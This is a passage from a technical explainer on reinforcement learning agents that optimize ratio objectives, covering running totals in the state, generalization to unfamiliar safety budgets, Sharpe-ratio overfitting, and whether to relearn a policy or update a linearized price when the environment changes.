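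Starting totals can also follow a schedule during training. According to *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusting the initial safety budget this way can reduce the number of violations that occur in training.

### Tests at unfamiliar budgets

A remaining budget is a limit minus a running total, so experiments with budgets offer some evidence about ratio agents. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but a few runs exceeded the limit. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits better. Because 40 and 80 fall inside that range, this result supports varied training but doesn't show that the policies can extrapolate.

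Another of their experiments shows that a narrow test can hide the need for a running total. When they removed the remaining budget from the state, a pendulum agent still performed competitively, because every test run started from nearly the same position and used the budget at a similar rate. A double-pendulum agent without this input performed much worse at its task, apparently because it left part of its budget unused to be safe.

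Language models may extrapolate better because they can already interpret larger numbers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports on agents that receive a limit on their number of steps. The largest limit in training was 29, but a 9-billion-parameter model's score kept rising at higher limits, on harder tasks that included unfamiliar apps. The rise alone is weak evidence of extrapolation, since a larger limit lets almost any agent do more, but the agents also kept their advantage over agents trained without regard to the budget.

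An agent that optimizes a ratio has two running totals in its state, and their combination can be new even when each total is within the range seen in training. In *CORMA* (2026), agents faced several safety budgets in combinations absent from training. A Transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, received the budgets directly as inputs and kept earning high task scores, but it did not reliably respect all the limits. A network with separate components for each limit did better. An agent whose training records were all near 50% could have similar trouble with a record of 90 out of 100.

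Some agents receive a desired future return as an input and learn from recorded runs which actions went with it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training does not constrain what such an agent does when the requested return is far above any in the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives a condition for avoiding this problem at the start of a run: the policy that collected the data must have had some chance of achieving the requested return. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, one model that predicts future states generally gave better results with targets outside the range of the data. An exaggerated request may therefore still lead to good actions, but this is less reassuring for running totals, because the agent needs them to tell which action is right.

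### The Sharpe ratio in later years

In the portfolio experiment from the previous section, the advantage of training on the exact Sharpe ratio disappeared when the agents were tested on new market data. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* reports these average Sharpe ratios, with standard deviations across sets of agents in brackets.

| Period | Trained on the exact ratio | Trained on the approximation |
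|---|---|---|
| training years | 13.33 (1.14) | 10.51 (1.65) |
| evaluation year | 1.35 (0.15) | 1.43 (0.18) |
| test year | 0.51 (0.09) | 0.53 (0.26) |

The small differences in the later years are within the spread between sets. The test year is the cleaner comparison because the researchers had used the evaluation year to choose which agents to test.

They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the agents learned details of the training years that did not recur. They expect the exact ratio to give consistently better results once overfitting is solved, for example by training on realistic simulated markets, but they did not test this. Both groups of agents lost about 95% of their Sharpe ratio between training and test, so running totals can't be the main cause, though they may have contributed. One of the extra inputs is the number of returns so far. If training runs always began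 on the same day, this number would identify the date and make it easier for the agents to memorize good trades.

### Relearning a policy or correcting a price

Suppose the coin changes and now lands heads 60% of the time. The fraction of heads is still the right score, but the old policy wrongly stops at 16 heads and 12 tails, or 57.1% heads, when the player could secure at least 60% by continuing to flip. If the agent keeps learning, it will eventually learn from its rewards to keep flipping at that point.

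Further learning doesn't necessarily help an agent that maximizes the linearized reward $n-\lambda d$. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the environment, so when the environment changes, more experience with the old value can make the agent better at maximizing the wrong total. For example, an outdated $\lambda$ led an agent to choose a job that never succeeded.

| Remedy | If learning has stopped | If learning continues |
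|---|---|---|
| running totals with reward $N/D$ | keeps the old policy | learns from a correct reward, but for many records |
| linearized reward, fixed price | keeps the old policy | may learn the wrong policy |
| linearized reward, updated price | keeps the old policy | can find the right policy, but the reward changes during learning |

If neither agent can learn any more, running totals have no general advantage, because both agents follow policies that suited the old environment.

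Updating the price corrects the linearized reward, but every update also changes the values the agent has learned. Yu and colleagues describe this difficulty for agents that must keep a long-run average within a limit. The usual method adds a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, which plays the same role as a price. An earlier algorithm updated the multiplier once every $H$ steps, which added a term of order $\sqrt{HT}$ to the regret bound over $T$ steps. Yu and colleagues avoid this term by tracking the accumulated violation in the state, which keeps the reward function fixed. The penalty for a further violation still adapts, because it depends on the state.

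On the other hand, a price is a single number, and once it is right the agent needs only one choice for each original state. An agent with running totals may have to revise its choices for thousands of records. Relabeling reduces the experience needed, because the rule for updating the totals hasn't changed. The remedies also serve different objectives, so a designer who wants the expected ratio can't switch to a price just because it is easier to update.

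Some changes require no relearning because the state already includes them. An agent that sees each task's chance of success can make its last decision by comparing that chance with its current ratio, and this rule stays correct even if hard tasks become more common. Earlier decisions may still need to change, because they depend on which tasks are likely to come next.
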